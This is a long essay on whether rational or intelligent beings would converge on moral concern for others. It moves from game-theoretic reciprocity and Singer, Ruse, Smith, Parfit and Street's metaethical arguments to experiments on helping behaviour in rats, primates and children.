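Cooperation does at least as well when R ≥ T(1 − w) + wP, which rearranges to

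w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

For the usual payoffs this is 2/4, or 0.5. At 0.5 both policies earn 6 on average, while at 0.9 cooperation earns 30 and defection earns 14.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit strategies for this game to computer tournaments. Every strategy played every other, as the Axelrod documentation's *Background to Axelrod's Tournament* describes. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit for tat, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. Several entrants tried to improve on tit for tat in a second tournament, but it won again.

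Because tit for tat forgives quickly, it needs a somewhat higher chance that the players will meet again. A partner could alternate between defecting and cooperating, collecting T and S in turn. Steady cooperation matches or beats this only if w is at least (T − R)/(R − S), which is 2/3 for the usual payoffs.

Axelrod and Hamilton's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1981) applied the repeated prisoner's dilemma to organisms from bacteria to primates. Cooperation may not evolve even when two players are likely to meet again, because a population that always defects is also stable. A single newcomer that plays tit for tat in such a population loses the first round and gains nothing later. Cooperation can start more easily in a cluster of relatives, who already have some reason to help each other.

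The derivation doesn't depend on being a mammal, or even on having a brain. Natural selection can favour fair dealing in any lineage whose members meet often, can tell who cheated them, and can help or hurt each other about equally. Intelligent creatures could also work out its advantages for themselves. This supports convergence on certain rules but, as Singer admits, a creature could keep every one of them without caring at all about its partners.

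He also gives a reason why real concern for others might evolve. Two people who care about each other will cooperate even in a single prisoner's dilemma, and they will do better than an egoist whose partners can see what she is like. Good motives may therefore be an advantage where animals can judge one another's motives, but the advantage disappears if those motives can be faked.

### Those who cannot repay or retaliate

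The formula also implies that reciprocity fails to protect partners who are too weak to retaliate effectively or who have nothing to offer. P is what a defector gets each round after its partner has turned against it. If the partner is so weak that P is 4, the required chance of meeting again is (5 − 3)/(5 − 4) = 2, but no probability can be greater than 1. Once P is as large as R, no amount of future contact makes cooperation the better choice. The same is true when a partner has nothing to offer, because R then falls to the level of P or below.

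Fair dealing among equals is therefore compatible with complete ruthlessness towards everyone else. The philosopher Joel Kupperman imagined such a case in 1991, and *Xenophilosophy and the Knowledge of Ourselves* (Asla, 2017) retells it. Aliens called Throgs, no more intelligent than humans but with much better technology, conquer the Earth. After a peaceful period, they discover that they enjoy watching humans be flayed alive. Human philosophers try to talk them out of it. The Throgs consider each argument but are unconvinced, because they recognise only duties that arise from the conditions of Throg life or from agreements between equals, and humans are not their equals.

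Reputation might help the weak a little. If Throgs choose their friends partly by how they treat the helpless, a cruel Throg could lose friends. But this works only if other Throgs already dislike cruelty to humans, or take it as a sign of how someone will treat Throgs. It may be a poor sign, since humans who enjoy hunting can be reliable friends.

### Singer's escalator

Singer thought that reasoning could protect those whom kinship and reciprocity leave out. He was responding to the biologist Edward O. Wilson, whose *Sociobiology* (1975) had suggested that scientists might take over ethics from philosophers. Singer agreed that ethics began in the social behaviour of animals, but thought Wilson had ignored what happened when those animals began to reason.

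Singer's argument starts with early humans who already help their kin and return favours. Once they can talk, they can ask each other for reasons. A dog may growl at one stranger and wag its tail at another without explaining why. But a woman who takes other people's nuts and lets nobody take hers will have to explain why the two cases differ, and "because it benefits me" will not persuade the group. She might say that good warriors deserve more nuts. Even if she says this only because she is a good warrior, it commits her to giving the same share to anyone who fights as well, and to accepting less if her own skills decline.

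So far, she needs to be impartial only within her group. Singer extends the argument by comparing reasoning to an escalator whose top is out of sight. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes once opened Euclid's geometry at a theorem he thought impossible, and followed the proof back step by step until he had to accept it. Learning to count led people to square roots and prime numbers, which nobody had set out to find. In the same way, someone who has accepted that her interests do not matter more just because they are hers may ask why her society's interests should matter more than another's. She cannot answer only that it is her society, because she has already rejected that kind of answer. Singer thought this reasoning should end only when it includes every creature that can feel pleasure or pain.

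Singer expected the same tendency in rational, social beings "whether on earth or in some remote galaxy", though he allowed that the forces against it might be much stronger or weaker there. This is a version of the claim that reasoning leads to shared values, limited to social beings. *Xenology*, a study of possible alien life and civilisations, speculates that intelligent octopuses that lived alone might have no notion of truth or reciprocity, because they would have nobody to justify themselves to.

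Singer cites French inheritance law as historical evidence. Foreigners could not inherit property in France until 1790, when the revolutionary assembly gave them the right in the name of human brotherhood. Napoleon's legal code then limited it to citizens of countries that gave the French the same right, and in 1819 France removed the limit. Singer also notes that Jewish, Confucian, Indian and Stoic thinkers, working in very different cultures, arrived at something like the Golden Rule. These examples suggest that humans tend towards wider concern when they argue about ethics, but they are weak evidence about other minds, because everyone involved was human. The sociologist Edward Westermarck had explained the same trend by the growth of communities, which extended people's sympathies. Singer replied that both explanations could be true.

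Another puzzle is why natural selection has not eliminated concern for strangers, which disadvantages the helper and brings nothing in return. Singer answered that the ability to reason is too useful to lose, and that seeing the case for wider concern is essentially the same ability. He admitted that evolution would have separated the two if it could easily have done so. In the Throgs, the two are separate. If such creatures are possible, Singer's explanation may describe something particular to humans. If they are not, we still need an explanation of what would prevent a good reasoner from being a Throg.

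### Ruse on Andromeda

In "Is Rape Wrong on Andromeda?" (1985), the philosopher of biology Michael Ruse asked which parts of morality extraterrestrials would share. As Asla describes it, Ruse chose the prohibition of rape because humans feel so strongly about it, and questioned whether it would hold on every planet, since it might depend on accidents of our biology, such as our having two sexes. Asla also lists Ruse among those who have suggested that aliens might share some broader principles, including the greatest happiness principle.

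Singer could accept much of this. His principle requires giving equal weight to similar interests, so beings with different interests would need different rules. A species without sex would not need a rule against rape, just as Cobbe's immortals did not need one against murder.

Singer and Ruse mainly disagree about cases in which someone suffers and everyone else's evolved feelings approve. In a later essay Ruse gives a milder version of Darwin's bee example, in which women's greatest duty is to throw their brothers out of the house as winter approaches. Singer would expect a reasoning bee to ask eventually why her brother's suffering counted for less than her own. Ruse thinks there is no truth about this for her to find. In Sommers's *An Interview with Michael Ruse* he calls morality "an invention of the genes rather than of humans". He and Wilson had already objected in *Moral Philosophy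 as Applied Science* (1986) to treating moral premises like mathematical propositions that are independent of human evolution. If they were right, Singer's comparison with counting would have the same weakness as Cobbe's comparison with geometry, because nobody could show the bee her mistake.

Ruse was not recommending the bees' way of life. In another essay, he insists that morality does not consist in "walking over the weak and the sick", and that facts about evolution cannot by themselves establish what anyone ought to do.

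Other philosophers expect alien morality to be more like ours. Holmes Rolston, in *Terrestrial and extraterrestrial altruism*, suggests that the Golden Rule may be as universally true as the theory of relativity. Richards (2019), in *The Fermi Paradox in Evolutionary Ethics*, agrees with Ruse that our morality comes from an evolved capacity but argues that a radically different moral system is impossible. The bee calculation makes that hard to accept, because a change in the queen's mating habits can reverse which young males a worker gains by protecting. The Golden Rule would not settle how bees should treat drones unless the bees already counted drones among those it covers.

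### From giving reasons to caring

Even if reasoning led every social species to impartial principles, their members might not care about them. A clever person can learn to give impartial reasons in public and still pursue her own interests in private. Singer conceded to Hume that reason alone cannot produce action, but thought that using a tool can change what people want. People built cars for transport, then found that they enjoyed driving. Similarly, in his view, people began to reason impartially to defend themselves to others, then found that they preferred to live by their conclusions.

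Singer explained this preference using the psychologist Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people find inconsistency unpleasant and try to remove it, much as they try to relieve hunger. But Singer saw two difficulties. People can get rid of the discomfort by adopting a convenient belief or by no longer thinking about the subject. And a thorough hypocrite is consistent, because her one principle is to serve her own interests and talking about ethics is one way she does so.

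He replied that few people could bear to live like that. It would mean deceiving even their friends, and most people have too much natural sympathy and too many ties to their community to do that. He added that people tend to be disappointed when they pursue only their own pleasure, and to find more satisfaction in some larger purpose.

This is a sensible answer about humans, but it relies on sympathy and a need for honest company, which humans did not get from reasoning. A Throg might feel sympathy for other Throgs and need their honest company, yet feel no strain when it flayed a human. Singer's own example of altruism, British blood donation, also leaves the role of reasoning uncertain. More than a million donors a year gave blood, without payment, to people they would never meet, and fewer than 2 per cent of the donors in one large survey gave self-interested reasons for starting. But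 94 per cent of the population did not donate, and Singer acknowledged that many of them must have reasoned as well as the donors did. Psychologists have since tested more directly whether better reasoners are kinder.

The argument also has a gap at an earlier step, before the question of motivation arises. The members of a group could agree that only the interests of those who can argue and return help count. This rule would exclude mice, drones and, for the Throgs, perhaps humans. Yet it is impartial in the way the warrior's reason was, since it applies to whoever proposes it and would exclude her too if she lost those abilities. To rule it out, Singer needed the stronger principle that similar interests count equally, whoever has them. In 1981 he defended that principle by elimination, arguing that any rival was either a personal preference, to be weighed along with everyone else's, or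 a claim to a mysterious moral truth independent of anyone's interests.

In an afterword to the 2011 edition, Singer withdrew this defence. It is a fact that one person's interests are one set among many, but the claim that they are no more important than other people's is a value judgement. If value judgements cannot be true, this one is only another preference. Singer had become more open to objective moral truths, which even beings that had evolved very differently would have reason to act on. But he also accepted that someone can recognise such a reason and not be moved by it. His example was a man about to spend a month on an island without a dentist, who knows that his tooth will soon be agonising but still walks away from the dental surgery to avoid a little discomfort that day.

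## Whether fully rational agents would agree, 1984 to 2012

Singer's man walks away from the dentist although he sees a reason to stay. The philosopher Michael Smith would say that he is being irrational, because a fully rational person who saw the reason would want to stay. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith argued that a person has a reason to do what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational. He thought that right and wrong depend on such reasons, and that the reasons exist only if all fully rational agents would want the same things. On his view, there would be no moral truths without this convergence.

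Other philosophers think moral truths would hold even if nobody agreed about them. Convergence still matters to them, because persistent disagreement among careful, well-informed thinkers would suggest that people have no reliable way of finding those truths.

### Smith's fully rational agents

Smith wanted to reconcile three claims: that moral judgements express beliefs about objective facts, that moral judgements motivate people, and that beliefs cannot motivate anyone by themselves. *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments* (Strandberg, 2024) describes the claims as individually plausible but apparently incompatible. Smith's answer was that a moral judgement is, roughly, a belief about what one would want if one were fully rational. Suppose a woman believes that she would want to give to famine relief if she were fully rational, but she has no wish to give. Her belief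 conflicts with her desires, and if she is rational, she will remove the conflict by coming to want to give. A belief could therefore lead a rational mind to a new desire.

Whether fully rational agents would agree depends on what full rationality includes. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, lists Smith's conditions, most of which came from Bernard Williams. The agent has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly, which includes imagining the options properly and making no mistakes about means to ends. Smith added that the agent is not depressed or apathetic and cares whether her desires form a coherent and justified whole, but the list does not include kindness.

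Smith argued that differences in taste don't show that fully rational agents would disagree, because a person's tastes are part of their circumstances. He preferred beer to wine, and no amount of information seems likely to change that sort of preference. But he and a wine drinker can agree that anyone who likes wine has a reason to visit a bar that sells good wine.

Sobel thinks this may well work for tastes but not for ideals, a distinction he takes from Allan Gibbard. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it. He also opposes cruelty, and he wants not to be cruel even if he someday comes to want to be. To converge, Smith's agents would have to agree about which preferences are mere tastes and share all their ideals, including personal ones such as always dressing well. An intelligent bee might regard killing drones as an ideal in this sense, and want to do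 it even if she grew fond of them.

Smith argued that reasons require this much agreement because a desire that depends on where a person happened to start is arbitrary, and arbitrary desires cannot justify anything. Sobel answered that his preference for chocolate ice cream is arbitrary in this way but still gives him a reason to choose chocolate. He added that if rational agents failed to converge, Smith would have to accept the odd conclusion that nobody had any reason to avoid pain.

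Smith pointed out, as evidence that fully rational agents would converge, that moral argument tends to produce agreement and has ended disputes that once seemed hopeless. Sobel replied that much of that agreement came from arguments that contained mistakes, relied on religious authority, or were addressed to people in no position to object. The parties also usually shared a moral vocabulary and upbringing. Smith needs cases in which people from radically different cultures came to agree because they had the facts and reasoned well. Even many such cases would concern only humans, whereas his claim covers every possible agent.

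Sobel concluded that Smith had not justified his optimism, which leaves open whether rational desires could converge. Hubin (1999), in *Converging on values*, was also pessimistic, and inferred that if there are reasons at all, either Smith had misunderstood what they are or they vary from person to person. The conditions for full rationality remove factual mistakes and inconsistencies, but two minds free of both can still want different things. Smith later tried to solve this problem by arguing that any ideal agent would want to help other agents have and use their rational capacities. Critics can ask why such an agent would not be content to protect her own capacities.

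### Pain on a Tuesday

Derek Parfit, an Oxford philosopher, had already argued that some desires are mistaken even when the person who has them has the facts right. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he described a man who cares in the ordinary way about his future pleasures and pains, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday. When Tuesday arrives, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. He has no strange beliefs about Tuesdays and knows that the pain will be his own. Parfit still thought the preference irrational, because the day of the week is no reason to care less about agony.

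If Parfit was right, a fully rational mind would lose this preference whatever it originally wanted. A defender of convergence could try to extend the point to compassion by saying that "it will happen to him and not to me" is no better a reason for indifference to pain than "it will happen on a Tuesday".

The American philosopher Sharon Street defended the Tuesday man in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009). If the man's preferences change at midnight, his earlier self will scheme to make sure the operation happens and his Tuesday self will try to cancel it, as if two people were fighting over one body. If he is indifferent on Tuesdays too, he may be more like a Buddhist monk who feels the heat of burning coals but stays calm. Street imagined a man of this second kind, called Indy, whose psychology goes through this cycle every week, perhaps because of some bizarre evolutionary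 history. Described this way, Indy no longer seems obviously irrational. Richard Chappell explains and criticises Street's argument in "Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009).

Chappell objects that Indy suffers less on Tuesdays, so he may be responding to how much he suffers and not to the date. To separate the two, Chappell imagines a machine that will give Indy either moderate suffering on Wednesday or intense suffering on Tuesday. If he picks Tuesday, the machine first convinces him that it is Wednesday, so that he cannot detach himself. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he cares about Tuesday suffering after all. If he chooses Tuesday, Chappell thinks he is as irrational as Parfit said. This is a good objection to Indy as a version of Parfit's man. But Chappell relies on intuition to judge the Tuesday choice irrational, and Street could reply that it only looks irrational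 to people who do not share the preference.

Gibbard's Caligula, named after the Roman emperor, is a more disturbing case because his eccentricity hurts other people. He is perfectly consistent and fully informed, and he aims only to make others suffer as much as possible. Gibbard used him against the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who had argued that anyone who values himself as a rational being must value others too. Caligula does not seem to contradict himself by refusing to value others.

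Street accepts that Caligula, as described, has most reason to torture people. On her view, our own values give the rest of us every reason to stop him, but we could not truthfully tell him that he had overlooked something. Parfit would say that he has overlooked the reasons that other people's agony gives him. Smith's position is harder, because he must either show that Caligula falls short of full rationality or admit that rational agents do not converge and that nobody has any reasons. Such a mind may be impossible, but the description contains no obvious contradiction. Anyone who thinks that reasoning leads every mind to compassion has to find a contradiction or explain what else would change Caligula.

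### Parfit's Convergence Claim

Parfit defended a different kind of convergence in *On What Matters* (2011). His Convergence Claim, as a later chapter, *Nietzsche’s Mountain*, explains it, is that almost everyone would reach similar normative beliefs under four ideal conditions:

- They know every other kind of fact that bears on the question.
- They all mean the same thing by words such as "reason" and "ought".
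- They have followed the arguments and thought them over with care.
- Nothing is distorting their judgement.

A normative belief is a belief about what people have reason to do, want or feel. Parfit's claim is about these beliefs, unlike Smith's, which is about desires. Parfit also did not think agreement makes anything true. He held that people know basic normative truths by intuition, and he worried that if their intuitions conflicted under ideal conditions, nobody would be entitled to trust those intuitions.

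Friedrich Nietzsche was a problem for Parfit because he sometimes wrote that suffering is good in itself. Parfit argued that Nietzsche did not believe this for most of his life. According to T. R. Edward, Parfit also thought that Nietzsche's own suffering had distorted his judgement, since believing that suffering was good helped him cope with it. Janaway, in *Attitudes to suffering*, thinks the disagreement is real, because Nietzsche had a plausible conception of well-being that conflicts with Parfit's.

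People can use the last condition to dismiss anyone who disagrees with them. A Nietzschean could say that a comfortable life at Oxford had distorted Parfit's view of suffering. To apply the condition fairly, we would need to recognise a distorting influence without first deciding who is right. The bee example makes this even harder, because if evolving in a hive counts as a distorting influence, then evolving in small bands of apes might count as one too.

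### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Street had turned this worry into an argument against moral realism in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). The paper defines realism as the view that some truths about value hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, including those we would have after reflection. Evaluative attitudes are desires, feelings of approval, and judgements about what counts in favour of what.

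1. Natural selection has greatly influenced the content of human evaluative attitudes.
2. A realist must say either that this influence had no relation to the independent truths about value or that it had some relation.
3. If it had none, most of our evaluative judgements are probably mistaken, unless we have been extraordinarily lucky.
4. If it had some, selection must have favoured ancestors who could recognise those truths, but biologists have a better explanation of our attitudes.
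5. Both options are unacceptable, so we should reject realism.

To support the first premise, Street points to judgements common in very different cultures. People think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, that a favour is a reason to do one in return, and that deliberate harm is a reason to shun or punish someone. Creatures who believed the opposite would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem to feel drawn to help those who have groomed them or shared food with them.

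Street argues that natural selection shaped simple tendencies to feel that certain acts are called for, rather than moral opinions themselves. People later reflected on those tendencies and sometimes rejected them, but if the tendencies had been different, their considered opinions would probably have differed too. She imagines humans who had evolved more like lions. Males would often feel that they ought to kill young that were not their own, and the mothers would not hold it against them. Street admits that the details of her evolutionary account are speculative, and says that her conclusion depends on the account being roughly right.

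Street explains the third premise by comparing a realist who sees no relation between selection and truth to someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat might arrive, but only by luck. One reply is that we can correct our values by reasoning about them. Street answers that we can only test some of our values against others, together with the facts, so if selection pushed all of them away from the truth, we are correcting bad judgements with other bad judgements.

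The fourth premise concerns what Street calls the tracking account, on which people believe that they should care for their children because it is true and because recognising such truths helped their ancestors to reproduce. Street argues instead that ancestors who held this belief looked after their children and so left more surviving children, whether or not the belief was true. Noticing a fire or a predator helps keep an animal alive, but it is hard to see what an animal gains by noticing an independent truth about parental duty, beyond what it gains by looking after its young. Street's explanation also covers attitudes that many people now reject. People everywhere tend to favour their own group, for example, and a realist who thinks this bias mistaken cannot explain it by saying that our ancestors saw that it was right.

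Street concluded that truths about value depend on the attitudes of those who value things, not that all our values are mistaken. On this view, if a person descended from lions thought everything through and still approved of killing another male's young, that approval would not be a mistake. We could still try to protect the young, because we have our own reasons to.

Realists have contested both options she gave them. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the tracking account fail, so a realist can accept that selection tracked moral facts. Others try to explain why our beliefs might be true without any tracking. Suppose pain is bad. Animals that hated pain avoided injury and left more young, so selection would have led us to a true belief about pain even though its truth played no part in the process. This shows that a realist's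 beliefs could be right without an unlikely coincidence, but only if we already assume that pain is bad. An intelligent bee could start by assuming that the good of the hive matters most, and use the same argument to conclude that selection had led bees to the truth.

### Impartial benevolence as an exception

In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) agreed that evolution casts doubt on much of ordinary morality. But they argued that evolution could not have produced Sidgwick's principle that one individual's good matters no more than another's, because selection favours care for oneself, one's relatives and partners who return favours.

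Like Singer in 1981, they explained belief in the principle as a by-product of the ability to reason, which selection favoured for its other uses. If the principle is true and knowable by reason alone, rational beings should tend to converge on it, and their agreement would not be the fluke Street described. They also argued that an intuition is more reliable if it still seems self-evident after careful reflection, if other careful thinkers have reached it independently, and if it has no plausible explanation in evolution or some other process unrelated to truth. In their view universal benevolence meets these conditions and egoism does not, so Sidgwick need not have left the two in conflict.

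By this argument, neither the sense of Darwin's bees that killing drones is a sacred duty nor the human sense that family comes first deserves trust. If an intelligent bee and an intelligent human each discounted the intuitions that evolved to serve their ancestors' needs, both would arrive at impartial concern for everyone.

Agents who all accepted the principle might still disagree about what to do. Kahane (2014) points out in *Evolution and Impartiality* that the principle requires us to count everyone's good equally but doesn't tell us what anyone's good is. To guide action, it has to be combined with something like the belief that suffering is bad, and few beliefs are easier to explain by evolution. As Street remarked, a creature that enjoyed the feeling of its own bones breaking would have had few descendants. If an evolutionary origin discredits favouring one's family, it should also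 discredit the belief that suffering is bad. Perhaps that belief can be defended by saying that anyone in pain can tell that it is bad, but then a parent might claim to be just as certain that his own child comes first.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer had seen this problem and answered that if evolution could explain every theory of well-being, none would become less plausible relative to the others. Kahane thinks this misses the point. If the members of a cult learn that they admire their leader only because someone brainwashed them, they should not go back to arguing about which of his qualities is the greatest. Without a secure account of what is good for anyone, a bee and a human could be perfectly impartial and still disagree about almost everything. The bee might believe, for example, that a drone was better off dead by winter.

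The claim that evolution explains egoism is also doubtful. Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, argues that selection would favour a mixture of self-interest and concern for relatives, so the pure egoist's principle is at least as hard to explain by evolution as pure benevolence. Explaining a belief by its usefulness also need not discredit it, since arithmetical beliefs such as 7 + 5 = 12 are both useful and true. Crisp also doubts the evidence of independent agreement. De Lazari-Radek and Singer cite Jewish, Christian, Confucian, Buddhist and Hindu thinkers, but the principles of kindness in these traditions mostly concern particular roles or the return of favours, and fall far short of counting everyone equally.

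Even so, Crisp has moved towards their conclusion. He imagines visiting two planets. The rational beings on one are willing to sacrifice something valuable for no reason, and those on the other are entirely unselfish and give their own good no special weight. He doubts the first group's rationality more, which suggests to him that reason has more to do with promoting what is good than with whose good it is. But he is relying on his own human intuitions, and an egoist might feel differently about the second planet. Crisp also thinks that philosophers should suspend judgement when others who are equally competent disagree with them.

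### Knowing what is right and not caring

Even if Street's critics are right that reason can discover moral truths, a mind might discover them without changing how it acts. Whether this is possible depends partly on whether internalism, the view that moral judgement motivates by itself, is true. Externalists think a person who judges an act to be right also needs a further desire, such as a wish to do what is right, to have any motive to do it.

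According to Smith's version of internalism, a person who judges an act to be right will want to do it unless she is irrational. *Moral requirements are still not rational requirements* (Noordhof 1999) quotes and disputes one of Smith's arguments, which starts from the fact that we expect people to do what morality requires of them. Smith argued that moral requirements apply to rational agents simply because they are rational, so their rationality must be enough to justify our expectation. But "expect" can mean "predict" or "demand". A teacher may expect homework from every pupil, in the sense of demanding it, and still predict that half will not do it.

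Smith also argued from how good people change their minds. Suppose a good person means to vote for one party, and a friend convinces her that it would be right to vote for another. She will normally come to want to vote for the other party. An externalist can explain this by saying she wants to do whatever is right. Smith thought this made good people sound like fetishists about morality, when he believed they care directly about honesty, justice and their friends. Externalists can answer that she may care both about these things and about doing right, and that a decent person needs a general wish to do right when she does not yet know what is right.

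Parfit was a realist who thought moral truth did not depend on motivation. He distinguished accepting a principle, which meant believing it to be true, from following it or wanting to follow it. He understood a reason as a fact that counts in favour of doing something, even if the person who knows that fact feels no motivation to do it. On his view, there could be a world in which moral beliefs had no effect on what anyone wanted, and people there could know every moral truth and still be cruel.

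Internalism is compatible with an intelligent creature that is indifferent to morality. On Smith's version, a bee who judged that killing drones was wrong and felt no reluctance to kill them would be irrational, but she could still be superb at prediction and planning. On a stricter version, nobody can sincerely judge an act to be wrong without feeling some motive against it, so Caligula would never have made a moral judgement about torture. He could still know exactly which acts other people call wrong and use that knowledge to avoid getting caught.

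## Which animals help others: experiments since 1959

Philosophers can describe a clever creature that understands others' suffering and does not care, but we can't tell from the description how often such creatures arise. If intelligence usually brings concern for others, cleverer species should be more helpful. Since 1959, psychologists and biologists have given rats, monkeys, apes and birds chances to help one another, usually with no reward for helping. Rats have often helped, while chimpanzees, which are much better at solving problems, have often ignored the chance. In the largest comparison of primates, the amount of help mothers get with their young predicted a species' generosity far better than brain size did.

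### Companions in trouble

In 1959 the psychologist Russell Church reported that rats trained to press a lever for food pressed it less often once each press also shocked a rat in the next compartment. Rats that had earlier been shocked at the same time as another rat slowed down the most, while rats with no experience of shocks soon went back to pressing. The rats may have disliked causing pain, or the experienced ones may only have learned that another rat's squeals meant a shock was coming.

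In 1964 the psychiatrist Jules Masserman and his colleagues reported a similar experiment with rhesus monkeys, which pulled chains to get food. When one chain began to shock another monkey as well, 10 of 15 monkeys came to prefer the other chain. Two more stopped pulling either chain, one for 5 days and the other for 12, and went hungry. Monkeys were more likely to hold back if they had felt the shock themselves or had shared a cage with the victim. Going hungry for days is a lot to endure just to avoid an unpleasant noise. But none of these animals could walk away, so the experiments can't show whether they acted out of concern for the victim or to end their own distress. Batson later tried to separate these motives in human volunteers.

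Later experiments let animals help by acting rather than by holding back. In 2011 Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason put a rat in an arena with a cage-mate shut in a narrow plastic tube, whose door opened only from the outside. Without training, 23 of 30 rats learned over 12 daily sessions to open the door and free their cage-mate. Only 5 of 40 learned to open it in control conditions, such as an empty tube or a toy rat. When a second tube held chocolate chips, the rats opened both and usually left some chocolate for the other rat. *Exploring rodent prosociality*, a review of this research, credits the experiment with starting a series of similar studies.

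A rat might open the door because it wants company. Ben-Ami Bartal's team tried to rule this out by releasing the companion into a separate space, and the rats kept opening the door. But those rats had first learned to open it when doing so brought them company. In 2014 Alan Silberberg and his colleagues found that rats took little interest in the door if opening it had never led to contact. However, Nobuya Sato and his colleagues found in 2015 that rats opened a door for a cage-mate stuck in water but not for one that was dry and comfortable, although either would have been company. Rats that had been in the water themselves learned to help sooner. So rats probably want company, but a companion's distress seems to matter to them as well.

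Ben-Ami Bartal's team also showed in 2014 that rats are selective about whom they free. White rats freed strangers of their own strain but not strangers of an unfamiliar black-and-white strain. After living with one black-and-white rat for two weeks, they freed strangers of that strain too. White rats raised among black-and-white rats freed strangers of that strain but not strangers of their own. Contact rather than argument led the rats to help another strain, and Westermarck thought sympathy had spread among people in the same way.

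In February 2025 two Californian teams reported that mice tend unconscious companions. At the University of Southern California, a mouse that found its partner under anaesthetic first sniffed and groomed it, then bit its mouth and pulled out its tongue. Pulling the tongue helped to open the airway, and mice treated this way woke sooner. The helpers did more for partners they knew and stopped once the partner began to move. An inherited response to a limp companion would be enough to produce this behaviour, even if the mouse knew nothing about breathing.

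### Conflicting results from chimpanzees

In 2005 Joan Silk and her colleagues gave 18 chimpanzees a choice between two handles. Both handles brought the chooser the same food, but one also brought food to the next enclosure. The chimpanzees chose that handle no more often when another chimpanzee was in the next enclosure than when it was empty.

Keith Jensen and his colleagues used a stricter comparison, in which the companion was always present but sometimes could not reach the food. Their chimpanzees were equally indifferent. In 2007 the same group tested chimpanzees on the ultimatum game. One chimpanzee chose between two ways of dividing ten raisins. The other could accept by pulling the tray within reach, or refuse, in which case neither ate. The first usually chose the division that favoured itself, and the second accepted nearly any offer above zero. Human players often refuse low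 offers as unfair, even though they lose money by refusing.

In 2006, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that three young human-raised chimpanzees handed their caregiver things she had dropped and was reaching for, without getting a reward. The chimpanzees did not reliably help with less obvious problems, such as getting past an obstacle. In the same study, 18-month-old children sometimes solved these problems for an adult.

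The difference between these results is fairly typical. Brocard, Berton and colleagues (2025), in *The perception of prosocial agents by chimpanzees and humans*, note that animals generally seem kinder in tests where somebody needs help than in tests where they choose who gets food. This may be because food makes animals competitive, or because an outstretched hand makes the need obvious.

Some chimpanzees may also have misunderstood the choice tests. *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species* (Marshall-Pescini, Dale and colleagues, 2016) cites one experiment in which chimpanzees could walk round and eat the food meant for their partner. Even so, they pulled the right tray only 58 per cent of the time, so some of their apparent indifference may have been confusion. Judith Burkart and Katja Rueth reported in 2013 that even preschool children fail one version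 of the test because it demands too much attention. The assistance tests have problems too. In 2016 Claudio Tennie and his colleagues found that chimpanzees were about as likely to work a device when it kept food from a companion as when it delivered food, which suggests that they liked working the device.

Chimpanzees may notice kindness much as humans do but be less motivated to act kindly. Brocard's team showed short films of social encounters to 16 students and 4 chimpanzees, who then touched one of the two individuals on a screen. The team found no difference between the species in how the kindness of an act affected their choices. This result is consistent with a difference in motivation rather than perception, but the study tested only four chimpanzees, and touching a picture is a weak sign of what an ape thinks about the individual in it.

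### The group service test

By the early 2010s researchers had tested many primates, but with such different devices that they could not tell whether differences in the results came from the species or the tests. Burkart, Allon and colleagues (2014), in *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, gave the same test to 24 groups from 15 species: two species of lemur, nine of monkey, two of gibbon, chimpanzees and humans. The humans were three groups of Swiss kindergarten children aged between four and seven. The animals stayed in their home cages with their groups and were not kept hungry.

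The apparatus was a board just outside the cage, with a handle at one end and a food bowl on top. An animal could pull the board within reach, but the board ran on sloping rails and slid away as soon as the animal let go. After the animals had got used to the board, the test had four main stages.

1. The experimenters fixed the board within reach and put out 35 pieces of favourite food, one at a time. How evenly the group divided them served as a measure of social tolerance.
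2. They released the board and put the food near the handle, so that an animal could pull with one hand and eat with the other. Each animal had to succeed seven times.
3. They moved the food more than two arm's lengths from the handle. An animal that pulled now got nothing, but if it held on for long enough, another could take the food. Each group had five sessions of 70 such trials, alternating with sessions in which the experimenter touched the bowl with a stick and left it empty.
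4. In groups that kept giving, a fine mesh then blocked access to the food. Animals that had been pulling in order to feed others should gradually have stopped.

A group's score was the percentage of trials in the last two food sessions in which a member received food. Every animal had plenty of time before then to learn that pulling brought it nothing. The team counted only food from animals that pulled significantly more often when the bowl held food. They also checked that giving did not depend on begging, because they wanted to measure proactive prosociality, which means helping without being asked.

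Golden-headed lion tamarins, monkeys about the size of a squirrel, delivered food in 98.6 per cent of trials in their last regular session. Chimpanzees did so in 12 per cent of trials over the last two sessions, and lion-tailed macaques never did. Capuchins, which are known for using tools, delivered food too rarely for the team to analyse who gave to whom.

### Comparing the explanations

Researchers had suggested several reasons why some species might be more generous. Giving might require intelligence, perhaps to understand what others want or to resist grabbing the food. It might also come from social tolerance, hunting together, strong bonds (between males, between females or between mates), or allomaternal care, which is help from others in raising a mother's young. Burkart's team used brain size as a stand-in for cognitive ability, because primates with larger brains tend to do better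 on cognitive tests. They used living in groups that regularly split and rejoin as a stand-in for self-control.

They fitted a separate statistical model for each predictor and allowed for the fact that close relatives tend to resemble each other. They then compared the models using AICc, the Akaike information criterion corrected for small samples:

AICc = 2k − 2 ln L + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

L measures how probable the observed results are under the model, k is the number of estimated quantities in the model, and n is the number of species. A better fit lowers the score, and extra complexity raises it because a complicated enough model can fit almost anything. One score means little by itself, so researchers compare each model's score with the lowest. By a common rule of thumb, a model that scores more than 10 points above the lowest has almost no support.

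| Predictor | Gap without humans | Gap with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Allomaternal care | 0 | 0 |
| Bonds between mates | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Social tolerance | 18.4 | 20.8 |
| Brain size | 19.9 | 29.3 |
| Bonds between females | 20.5 | 24.3 |
| Cooperative hunting | 23.6 | 29.4 |
| Bonds between males | 23.8 | 29.4 |
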